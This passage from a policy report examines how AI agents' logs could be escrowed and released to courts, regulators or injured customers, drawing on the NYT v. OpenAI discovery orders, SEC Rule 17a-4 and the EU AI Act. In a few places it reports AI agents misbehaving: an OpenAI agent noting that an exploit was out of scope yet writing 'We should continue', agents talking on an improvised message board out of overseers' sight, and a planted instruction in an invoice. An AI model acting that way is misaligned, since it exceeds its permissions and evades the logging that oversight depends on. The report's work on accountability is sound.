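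### Assessors with access to internal transcripts

In October 2026 METR proposed giving outside assessors access to AI companies' internal transcripts. This is an alternative to escrow, because the logs can stay with the company while independent people read them. METR had already called for independent investigations after incidents, to examine how training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

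Assessors with regular access would not have to wait for anyone to declare an incident. They might have asked about the message board in May or questioned the decision of 27 June. They could also ask staff for explanations, which a custodian holding encrypted files can't provide. For internal tests, regular access seems more useful than a sealed deposit that nobody opens until a victim complains.

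But with access alone, the assessors could not tell whether a company had removed a transcript before they saw it, and the transcript could become unavailable if the company later withdrew its permission. The two arrangements could be combined, with the assessors receiving regular fingerprints of the logs and a custodian keeping encrypted copies. If the assessors found signs of harm to someone outside the company, they could order the custodian to preserve the relevant logs and could tell the victim to file a request.

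## Release by court order: the ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can order a company to keep records or hand them over, whatever an escrow contract says about release. In the best-documented example, a court had to decide who could read millions of private ChatGPT conversations. Most were ordinary chats, not agents' activity logs, but a court would face the same decision about a bank's agent logs.

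The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar suits. The plaintiffs say OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for people who haven't paid. ChatGPT's logs would show how often it reproduces them.

### The order to stop deleting

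OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. It deletes requests that businesses send through its API, the interface for other companies' software, after 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the case's evidence disputes, refused but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data instead. When the publishers asked again in May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so. On 13 May, in *Order*, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

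In a second *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider. She recalled a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence. If many users did this, the surviving conversations, and any sample of them, would understate the copying.

OpenAI (2025) objected formally on 3 June that nobody had produced evidence of such users. It said it already kept tens of billions of conversations, and that by the publishers' own estimate at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. It added that API customers can't choose individual logs to delete, so they couldn't selectively remove evidence. OpenAI also complained that Wang had ruled a day after the publishers' letter, before it could respond. Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing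 the case, upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

In August, Wang approved a plan to test that inference by sampling chats marked for deletion, as MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reported. Under the sampling terms in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI searches the prompts in a test sample and a control sample for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". It then gives the publishers only the number of hits for each term, which only their outside lawyers may see. An escrow could use the same method to check whether a log is worth opening, if the key holders let a program run the search.

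The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) then ended OpenAI's continuing preservation duty as of 26 September, with both sides' agreement. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified, many of them news sites.

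The order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the model's answers, as its chief operating officer explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The order also could not recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. The preserved data goes back only to April 2025, probably because of the 30-day delay before deletion.

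But ZDR might not always protect future traffic. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing search site to start recording data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. Wang's order did not require that kind of recording.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

Under the preservation order, OpenAI kept the conversations, and only a small legal and security team there could open them. The publishers needed a production order to read any logs, and they sought one for a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business.

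The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. Their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations involved the plaintiffs' works, which would be about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. At the lower rate, a sample of one million would contain about ten such conversations.

OpenAI spent more than two months de-identifying the sample by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. It then offered to hand over only the relevant conversations, which it would find with keyword searches and n-gram matching, a method that looks for runs of words shared with an article. For the rest, it would supply labels from software that classifies conversations by type. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and on 7 November Wang agreed with them in a further *Order*.

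The main dispute was over whether the other 99.99% of the chats mattered. Wang held that they did, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles. A bank's defence could make unrelated logs relevant in the same way. If the bank argued that its agent was reliable and had made one unlucky payment, the customer's lawyer could ask for the logs of all the agent's other payments.

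OpenAI (2025) also told the court in December that de-identification was not enough, because it does not remove private details that don't name anyone, such as a medical problem or a trading strategy. The process may also fail to make people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 unnamed users, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI pointed out that Wang had treated the Times differently in *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (Wang, 2025), where she refused to make the newspaper hand over logs from its own AI tool. The Times had said that handing them over would expose its reporting.

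OpenAI's strongest precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the judge had not first limited it to relevant calls. Stein nevertheless upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He did not accept the comparison with wiretaps, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, since ChatGPT users knowingly send text to OpenAI, while wiretapped callers don't know anyone is listening. But few ChatGPT users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations.

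Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Wang had relied on the sample's small size, its de-identification and a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. A district judge can overturn this kind of ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have ruled the same way.

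OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But the publishers would have had to rely on their opponent's searches and labels, and they soon had more reasons to distrust them.

### Who knows what the logs contain

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models repeating protected text. OpenAI had only recently discovered them, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026).

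In July the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misdescribing its records. OpenAI had said that its logs were not readily searchable because it had to decompress them first. The publishers allege that it already had large stores of searchable, de-identified logs and that its false account forced them to accept the sample of 20 million. They had earlier complained that OpenAI's redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. These are one side's accusations, but a neutral custodian would have made some of them easier to check, because its receipts would show how many records existed and when each arrived.

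A custodian could not have de-identified the logs, because it can't read them while they are encrypted. Someone has to do it after the key holders release the keys and before the other side sees the records. If the bank does it, the customer may suspect the bank of hiding evidence, so the escrow contract should name an outside firm and say who pays.

Court proceedings are also slow. The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024, about 20 months before Stein's ruling. Under the bank's two-year limit, a log written that May would have been four months from deletion by the time of the ruling. The custodian and key holders therefore need a way to suspend deletion as soon as a lawsuit looks likely. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris, advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. The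 bank's daily keys would let it keep the logs from particular days, but not those of particular customers.

### How a court could reach an escrowed log

A US court could order several parties to help open the bank's log.

| Who receives the order | What they could supply | What might stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Its readable copy for the first 30 days; after that, its key share and its consent | Two other key holders must still take part |
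| The custodian | The encrypted logs, with receipts and dates of deposit | The Stored Communications Act, in a private lawsuit |
| A key holder | Its shares for the days in question | The holder may be abroad |
| The AI provider | Any logs or alerts it has kept | ZDR, or a customer who holds the only key |

A party to a US lawsuit must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include records that someone else stores. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to an employee who uses a personal AI agent for work. The employer may have the emails the agent sent, but the agent's instructions, drafts and approval records are in the employee's account. Whether the employer controls those records depends on its agreements with staff and on how the court defines control. Some courts ask whether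 a party has a legal right to the records, while others, including federal courts in New York, also ask whether it has the practical ability to get them.

If the bank can recall its encrypted files from escrow whenever it likes, it probably controls them under either test. If it can't, a judge could still order it to do whatever the contract allows, such as handing over its key share and withdrawing any objection. The contract's list of release triggers would not protect the bank, because two companies can't use a contract to keep evidence from a court.

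The customer's lawyer could also subpoena the custodian and the key holders, who are not parties to the lawsuit. Each could object, for instance that the request is too burdensome. Key shares are unusual evidence, but they would probably count as records, since the federal rules cover data "stored in any medium".

The Stored Communications Act might help the custodian refuse. This 1986 law bars companies that store or process communications for the public from disclosing their contents, with exceptions that include the customer's consent but not an ordinary civil subpoena. It is unclear whether the Act covers an escrow custodian, or whether an agent's notes to itself are communications. If the Act applies, the lawyer would have to get the bank's consent, or ask the judge to order the bank to give it, though the escrow contract might count as consent given in advance. OpenAI's two objections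 to Wang's orders did not rely on the Act. In a criminal case, the government could use a warrant.

Some of the log may also be legally privileged, for example if the agent read an email from the bank's lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge held that a defendant who fed his lawyers' advice into a consumer AI tool had given up privilege over that advice. The judge relied partly on the tool's consumer terms, and Arnold & Porter note that a business contract with stricter confidentiality might lead to a different result. Encryption should help the bank, because the custodian can't read the advice. But the bank has promised to let strangers read the log in some circumstances, and no court has said whether that promise weakens the privilege. A federal judge who orders a release can rule that it does not waive privilege in other cases. If the release is private, an agreement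 to preserve privilege binds only the parties, so their contract should let a lawyer remove privileged material first.

It is also untested whether a court could obtain customer-held logs in a suit against the provider. If the publishers sued over conversations that OpenAI's customers store encrypted under their own keys, OpenAI could say that it has no copy and couldn't decrypt one. The publishers could answer that OpenAI has the practical ability to get the logs, because its software reads them regularly and its contracts set the terms of storage. OpenAI's argument seems stronger if the customer alone controls the key. If that argument succeeded, the publishers would have to subpoena the customers individually, perhaps thousands of them.

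### Foreign key holders and secret orders

One version of the bank's contract requires a share from a key holder abroad, which would probably delay a US order and might occasionally defeat it. If the key holder were a trustee in Norway with no American business, a US judge would normally have to ask a Norwegian court for help instead of ordering the trustee directly. That could take months and might fail, since many countries limit the evidence they will collect for American lawsuits.

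This works only if the foreign holder is independent. If it has a New York office, the judge may be able to order that office to act. If it must follow the bank's instructions, the judge can order the bank to give those instructions. A judge who thought the bank had chosen foreign holders to keep evidence from the court could also penalise it, perhaps by letting a jury assume the log would have hurt its case. No court appears to have ruled on any of this for escrowed agent logs.

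Storing the encrypted files abroad would achieve less. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. Foreign privacy laws don't automatically prevent a US court from ordering a company to produce data, though they can influence the terms. Wang's first order applied despite such laws, but the later agreement left out most European data.

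Foreign courts can also seek logs, but they usually have to ask a US court to collect evidence from an American custodian. Agreements under the CLOUD Act let British and Australian authorities make some demands directly. A custodian or key holder in another country would also have to obey that country's courts, so using a foreign holder to protect the log from one government partly exposes it to another.

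Secret demands are harder to guard against. US law lets a judge forbid a communications provider to tell its customer about a government demand. If the custodian received such an order, the bank would lose the week its contract gives it to object. The government would still need key shares from three holders, and any of them could challenge the demand. But a holder has less reason than the bank to pay for a challenge and knows little about the log's contents.

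Even in open court, the people in the logs may have no say. Someone tried to join the Times case to object that the publishers were intruding on outsiders' privacy, but the court refused on procedural grounds. The bank's customers would at least have a trustee who holds a key share. The escrow contract should provide for the trustee's legal fees and require the trustee to tell the judge about the customers' interests.

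### Agents' notes as evidence against a company

Logs can also be evidence of what a company knew or intended, which lawyers usually have to infer from emails and diaries. In March 2026 a Delaware court relied heavily on the ChatGPT conversations of the chief executive of Krafton, a games publisher. Krafton had bought a studio and promised up to $250 million more if the studio met its sales targets. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that the chief executive had followed most of ChatGPT's advice on how to avoid paying. The court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's head and extended the period for meeting the targets by more than eight months.

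Steptoe, another law firm, expects lawyers to use agents' own notes in the same way. During the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent wrote that a planned exploit was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A note like this looks like a confession, which matters in a patent or trade-secret case because damages or liability can depend on whether a company knew it was doing wrong.

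But the Krafton executive had read his own conversations. It is much less clear that a company knows what only its software has written. In the bank's case, the log contains a filter's warning that the account numbers differ. If an employee saw the warning and let the payment go through, the log would be powerful evidence against the bank. If nobody saw it, the customer's lawyer could argue that the bank should have noticed, but that would be an argument about carelessness, not intent. The agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why it acted.

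Escrow could make this dispute worse. US patent law treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A lawyer might argue that a bank did something similar by sealing its own logs. The argument would be weak if the bank routinely sealed every log and had no suspicions, but much stronger if it had ignored several alerts about the agent.

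Companies therefore have reasons to keep fewer records. After Wang's preservation order, Willison suggested that OpenAI's paying API customers might move to providers whose retention promises a court had not overridden. By late 2025 companies were rushing to sign zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). Under escrow, they would have to keep more records. A bank that kept its logs for two years instead of 30 days would have about 24 times as much material for an opponent to request.

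The log could also help the bank, for example by showing that the planted instruction was too well hidden for any reasonable filter to catch. But the bank has to decide whether to keep logs before it knows what they will contain. Its lawyers may well advise against keeping them unless a law or a regulator requires it.

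## Release to a regulator: US broker-dealer records and the EU AI Act

US securities law doesn't let a firm's lawyers decide whether to release its records to the regulator. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep records of their trades, accounts and business messages, most of them for three or six years. From 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also required firms that kept records only electronically to name an outsider who could retrieve them for the regulator if the firm failed to produce them. The outsider did much the same job as a key holder, but this was not escrow because the firm was still responsible for its own records. The SEC made the arrangement optional about 25 years later.

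### What the outsider promised

Unlike a paper file, an optical disc can't be read without the right equipment, software and passwords. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC doubted in 1997 whether electronic storage was reliable, accessible and hard to forge, so it attached several conditions to its use.

Under one arrangement in SEC Rule 17a-4, an outside party signed an undertaking and filed it with the firm's examining authority, usually FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The outside party promised to promptly give regulators any information they needed to download the firm's records. It also promised to download a record in readable form if the firm failed to do so, after reasonable notice to the firm and once the outside party had the disc or other storage medium. The SEC (2022) describes both promises in the release that amended the rule.

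The outsider did not need to store anything, so if a firm hid or destroyed its discs, the outsider would have had nothing to open. While the discs existed, it had to be able to access and download the firm's electronic records, including client information. Unlike one of the bank's key holders, it could act alone.

The old rule also required a firm either to be ready to give regulators everything they needed to open and search its records, or to place an up-to-date copy of the file formats, source code and documentation in escrow. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) lists the escrow option as eliminated, and the SEC received no comments on its proposal to remove it. Firms must now keep the information themselves and produce it on request. An investigator who decrypts a two-year-old log from the bank's escrow may likewise need information about tools and formats that the bank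 has since replaced. The bank should therefore deposit their documentation along with the logs.

### Why the SEC made the outsider optional

Firms told the SEC that the requirement was outdated and that giving a third party access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". In 2021 the SEC proposed that a senior officer of the firm make the promises instead of the third party.

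Several companies that sell compliance services to brokers objected. One of them, NCC Group, argued that a firm has a reason to cooperate from the start if someone else can independently supply its records, because it gains little by refusing. Another, 17a-4 LLC, said the real value lay in regular meetings that brought a client's compliance and IT staff together. Both companies stood to lose business, but that doesn't determine whether NCC Group's argument is sound.

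The SEC's final amendments, which brokers had to follow from May 2023, let each firm either keep an unaffiliated third party or name an executive officer who has access to the records. The SEC reasoned that some firms would prefer to keep the job in-house for security reasons, while others trust a third party's security and may already store records with one. The officer can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible for keeping the promises. When an industry group objected that no senior executive could know every password, the SEC replied that the officer could rely on the specialists and on a list of where the firm keeps its records.

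If the only employee with the password to a file has left, an officer of the firm can open it for the regulator as well as an outsider can. But the officer is also one of the firm's managers, so he or she is a poor safeguard if the managers want to hide the file. The officer's signature and the threat of punishment may be enough to make a broker release its records, because it depends on the SEC's approval to stay in business. The bank's defrauded customer has no such power over the bank, so independence matters more in an escrow that customers can use.

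The security complaint was strong mainly because the outsider could read everything. Splitting the key among five holders would largely address that concern, but the bank would then have to manage five outside relationships instead of one.

### Unalterable storage and audit trails

Brokers complained about cost mainly because of another condition, which required them to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase (WORM, for "write once, read many"). LPL Financial told the SEC that such systems were expensive to build and maintain and that it used them only to comply with the rule. Another firm described copying records out of its everyday systems into a less convenient one. Fidelity said examiners usually asked for data from the everyday systems.

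The SEC agreed that its staff rarely asked for the unalterable copy, except when they suspected that someone had changed a record. An escrowed log would probably be requested just as rarely. It would seem like a waste of money for years, until the outcome of a dispute depended on whether it matched the bank's own version.

Since the amendments, brokers can use an audit trail instead. The everyday system may change or delete a record, but it must log each change, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also be able to recreate the original. Trade associations wanted a standard that required only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome", which here is the ability to produce the original of any changed record.

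The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as unalterable storage does. It seems to do so against accidental changes and most employees, but the firm runs the system that keeps the trail. An administrator who could edit both the record and the trail could change a record undetected, unless an outside party held fingerprints like those described earlier.

The audit trail also covers only the final records that the rules require, not drafts. A broker's list of the day's trades may update constantly, and the firm doesn't have to preserve each version. Under the same approach, the bank could keep a record of its agent's payment but lose the steps that led to it. A rule for agent logs would have to define the model's intermediate reasoning and the filter's warning as required records.

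### Encrypted records in someone else's storage

A separate part of Rule 17a-4 requires companies that store a broker's records to promise that they will let the SEC examine the records and will promptly supply complete copies. Cloud companies said they could not promise this because brokers often encrypt their files and only the broker can decrypt them. A log custodian would have the same problem.

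The SEC therefore wrote an alternative promise for cloud companies. The company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker, and agrees not to obstruct regulators' access to them and to help with it as far as it can. If the broker fails, the company owes the same help to the court-appointed trustee who winds it up.

But a cloud company can use this alternative only if the broker can open its records without the company's help. The SEC excludes arrangements in which the broker must first ask the company to transfer copies or decrypt them. A sealed escrow is designed to prevent the broker from opening the records alone. If a broker's only copy were in such an escrow, the custodian would have to give the traditional promise, which it could not keep without the key holders. A broker could still escrow its agents' logs, but probably only as an extra copy, which would add little secrecy.

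### Messages that never entered the system

These arrangements don't help with a record that the firm never captured. Since December 2021, the SEC has penalised dozens of firms whose employees discussed business by text message or on unapproved apps. These employees included supervisors and senior managers, many of whom used their own phones, so the messages often never reached the firm's archive.

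By August 2023, the SEC had counted 30 enforcement actions and more than $1.5 billion in penalties, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023), citing an SEC press release. A year later, the SEC announced another large round in *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). Those two figures total about $1.9 billion, excluding the smaller rounds in between. The trade publication Compliance Week counts nearly $3.6 billion, but it includes penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps.

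Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* reports the SEC's view that the firms' recordkeeping failures had probably deprived it of relevant messages in several investigations. Fining the firms did not recover those messages, and an outsider with full access to the firms' archives would not have found them there.

AI agents can also communicate off channel, as OpenAI's did on a message board they improvised. An agent at the bank might pass instructions to a second agent through a shared spreadsheet that neither log records. The penalised firms had to hire independent consultants to review how they captured messages, and the bank might benefit more from a similar review of its agents' tools than from a second custodian.

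### Automatic logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act tries to prevent such gaps by requiring high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education and credit decisions (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

The bank's payment agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't mention paying suppliers. In that case, the Act's rules on high-risk logs wouldn't apply to the agent's logs of the fraudulent invoice. An agent that decided whether individuals could have a loan would be covered, so suppose the bank also runs one.

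Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it into use under their own name. If the bank builds the lending agent on another company's model, the bank is the provider of the agent. It is also the "deployer", the Act's term for an operator.

Article 12(2) requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help its maker and deployer monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. It doesn't specify whether a lending agent's log must include the applicant's documents or the model's reasoning. A log of times, scores and decisions might be enough, but an investigator would learn much less from it than from the full log described at the start.

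Article 19 requires the maker to keep these logs, to the extent that the logs are "under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The second paragraph of Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX (2024), requires financial institutions to keep the logs with the other documents they must keep under financial regulation.

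### The 2026 delay

The European Union's Omnibus regulation, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these articles without changing their wording. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as the lending agent, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

Systems already in use get a longer exemption. If the bank launches its lending agent in November 2027, the logging rules won't apply until it significantly changes the agent's design. The length of the exemption will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, the bank might stay exempt for only a short time, since AI companies release new models every few months. Makers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

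Article 73 sets a different timetable for serious incidents. The maker of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about events such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most serious disruption to critical infrastructure. After reporting, the maker must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

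Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty to report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear which systems the duty covers before December 2027. A company could also have to report an incident before any law required it to keep the log needed to explain it.

If the lending agent were found to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank would have to report it, but Article 73 doesn't require the bank to attach its logs or tell the applicants. An escrow contract could make that report trigger the release of the logs. Staying silent would then be riskier for the bank than if it had only promised privately to declare incidents.

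### When logs are "under their control"

Under Article 21, the maker of a high-risk system must give an authority access to the system's automatic logs if the authority sends a reasoned request. This duty, too, covers only logs under the maker's control. The Act doesn't define control, and no court can have applied these articles yet, so the wording is the only guide to whether the duty covers logs held elsewhere.

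Suppose an AI company sells a finished lending agent to a bank, and the bank stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys, as in the new Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements. The AI company can probably tell the authority that it doesn't control the logs. The bank then has to keep them as the deployer, but Article 21 mentions only makers, so the authority would have to rely on its own powers of investigation and the bank's general duty to cooperate. If the AI company had a zero data retention (ZDR) contract and the bank kept no copy, the authority would get no logs, and the bank could be in breach of Article 26.

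If the bank can recall its logs from a custodian whenever it likes, they are surely still under its control. A sealed deposit is harder to classify. After the bank deletes its readable copy on day 30, it can't open a log without two other key holders. The bank might then argue that it no longer controls the logs and so has no duty to produce them. That would be a strange result, because a company could avoid giving the authority evidence by storing it somewhere safer.

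An authority could reasonably reply that the bank controlled the logs when the agent wrote them, had to keep them for six months, and failed to do so if it gave up control after 30 days. The bank could avoid this argument by keeping a readable copy for six months, but it would then lose the secrecy that the escrow was meant to provide. Alternatively, the contract could list a reasoned request from an authority as a release trigger and require the key holders to comply.

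The second solution could fail under the 3-of-5 rule. For a bank's own lending agent, the authority will usually be its financial supervisor, which may already be one of the five key holders. The bank and the supervisor would then have only two of the three shares needed. If the audit firm, the trustee and the AI provider all withheld their shares because they doubted the request, the bank could not comply with the law. The contract could let the holders check that a request is genuine and covers the right dates, but not let them decide whether the supervisor needs the logs.

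The EU AI Act requires makers and deployers to keep logs and sets how long they must keep them, but it neither requires nor forbids escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy. It also has no equivalent of the outside party that can give the SEC a broker-dealer's records. If a company ignores an authority's request for logs, the authority has no other source and must compel the company to provide them.

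### The AI Office's new powers

The Omnibus made that easier for one group of systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A ready-made agent from Anthropic or OpenAI would usually fall into this group, but the lending agent would not if the bank built it on another company's model. For high-risk systems in the group, the maker reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

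The AI Office can ask for information through a simple request or a binding formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a false answer. If a company doesn't comply with a formal decision, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it does. Officials can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data on any medium, question staff and seal records while they inspect.

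The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data the Office needs to check compliance, much as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help with its work. Both powers could apply to logs, but neither requires a company to deposit them in escrow in advance.

These powers apply to "operators", which in the Act means makers, deployers, importers and similar businesses. A records company that only stores encrypted files doesn't seem to be an operator, so the AI Office would have to send a retention order to the depositor, which would then tell the custodian to suspend deletion.

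A company under investigation can offer commitments that the AI Office then makes binding. It could offer to place its agents' logs with an independent custodian, and the AI Office could impose daily penalties if the company later stopped doing so. The Omnibus doesn't mention this use of commitments, but it may be the easiest way to give escrow legal force in the EU without a new law.

### State laws in the US

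US state AI laws have so far mainly required reports and documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office, normally within 15 days. The act doesn't give that office or outside auditors a right to read agents' logs, though the attorney general could seek them in an ordinary investigation.

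Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have gone a little further by letting the attorney general require a company to hand over its impact assessments and the records behind them within 90 days of a request. Those records describe how the company judged its system's risks, not what the system did on a particular day. Handing over privileged material would not have waived the privilege, a protection the bank would also want for its logs.

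### How the requests compare

| | Who may ask | What they must show | How soon | How the firm can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The SEC, self-regulatory bodies and state securities regulators | Only that the request is reasonable | Promptly | The undertaking sets out no procedure; the firm gets notice before the outsider steps in |
| EU AI Act, Article 21 | A competent authority | Reasons for the request | No stated deadline | No procedure in the article; other EU and national rules apply |
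| AI Office, by formal decision | The AI Office | The legal basis, the purpose and what it needs | By a date in the decision | It can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision |
| The bank's escrow contract | An injured customer or another named requester | Evidence that meets the contract's conditions | After a week for objections, once three holders agree | It can object to all five key holders |

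Regulators need much less justification to get records than the bank's customer does. A broker agrees to inspection as a condition of doing business, and the SEC doesn't have to suspect anything before it asks for a file. Key holders used to weighing evidence of a loss might wrongly demand such evidence from a regulator making a routine check, so the contract needs separate rules for customer and regulator requests.

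A regulator's access also does little for the customer. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to apply the AI Act, so it couldn't hand a log to someone who wanted to sue. A supervisor who read the bank's log after the fraudulent payment might fine the bank or order better filters, but the customer would still have to ask the key holders or a court for the record of what the agent had read.

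## Software source-code escrow and domain-name data escrow

The bank's defrauded customer can't use a regulator's powers, so it needs either a court order or a contract that already gives it a right to the log. For decades, software buyers have signed similar contracts that give them a program's source code if its supplier fails. Companies that sell domain names must deposit their customer records with an outside custodian. The people running both systems have had to decide who pays the custodian, what counts as a valid request and how to tell whether a deposit is usable.

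### The three-party agreement

Suppose the bank buys, from a small software vendor, the filter that checks its agent's invoices. The vendor supplies object code, which a computer can run but people can't easily read or change, and keeps the source code, which programmers write and edit. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a restaurant dish and source code to its recipe. Keeping the source code secret protects the vendor's design and its income from maintenance and updates, but if the vendor closes, nobody can repair the bank's filter.

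Under a source-code escrow agreement, the vendor is the depositor and the bank is the requester, whereas in the log escrow the bank is the depositor. The custodian is usually called an "escrow agent", a term unrelated to AI agents. Baldia, in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a practice note for lawyers, says the deposit should contain everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software without help, including build instructions, documentation and other companies' components. The vendor makes a new deposit with each release, or perhaps every 60 days while it is still writing the software.

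The contract also lists the release triggers, which commonly include the vendor ending support for the product, going out of business, laying off much of the relevant staff or materially failing to do what it promised. A customer can easily show that a vendor has closed, but the two sides can argue for months over whether a failure was material. Vendors therefore try to limit that trigger to serious breaches that they have not fixed.

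Log escrow needs objective triggers even more. If the contract allowed the release of the bank's log only after its agent had "malfunctioned", the customer would need the log to prove that it was entitled to the log. A payment above a set sum to an account that the supplier says is not its own is much easier to establish without the log.

### From notice to release

Baldia describes the usual procedure, which would work like this for the bank's filter:

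1. The bank tells the custodian in writing that a trigger has occurred and asks for the code.
2. The custodian informs the vendor, usually within five business days.
3. The vendor has a set period, usually 30 days, to reply that the trigger did not occur or that it has fixed the problem.
4. If the vendor doesn't reply, the custodian releases the code.
5. If the vendor objects, the custodian keeps the code while the two sides go through the contract's dispute procedure, often binding arbitration. It then waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or court.

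Many contracts also build a delay into the trigger. Kesslen and Satlin, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud*, give the example of a trigger that requires the vendor to have ceased operations for 60 days. If the vendor closed on 1 March, the bank could send its notice on 30 April. The custodian would pass it on by about 7 May and release the code on about 6 June, 97 days after the closure, even if nobody objected. Kesslen and Satlin explain that customers could accept this delay because the program meanwhile kept running on their own computers. A log requester can often wait too, as long as the custodian suspends deletion.

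In this procedure, the deposit is released unless the supplier objects. That suits a customer whose supplier has collapsed, because there may be nobody left to object. It would work badly for the bank's defrauded customer, because a bank under investigation still has lawyers, and one letter from them would keep the log sealed until an arbitrator ruled. In the worked example, the bank also gets a fixed period to object, but three key holders can then approve the release even if it has objected. The key holders therefore have to judge the request themselves, which software custodians leave to arbitrators and courts.

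### When the vendor goes bankrupt

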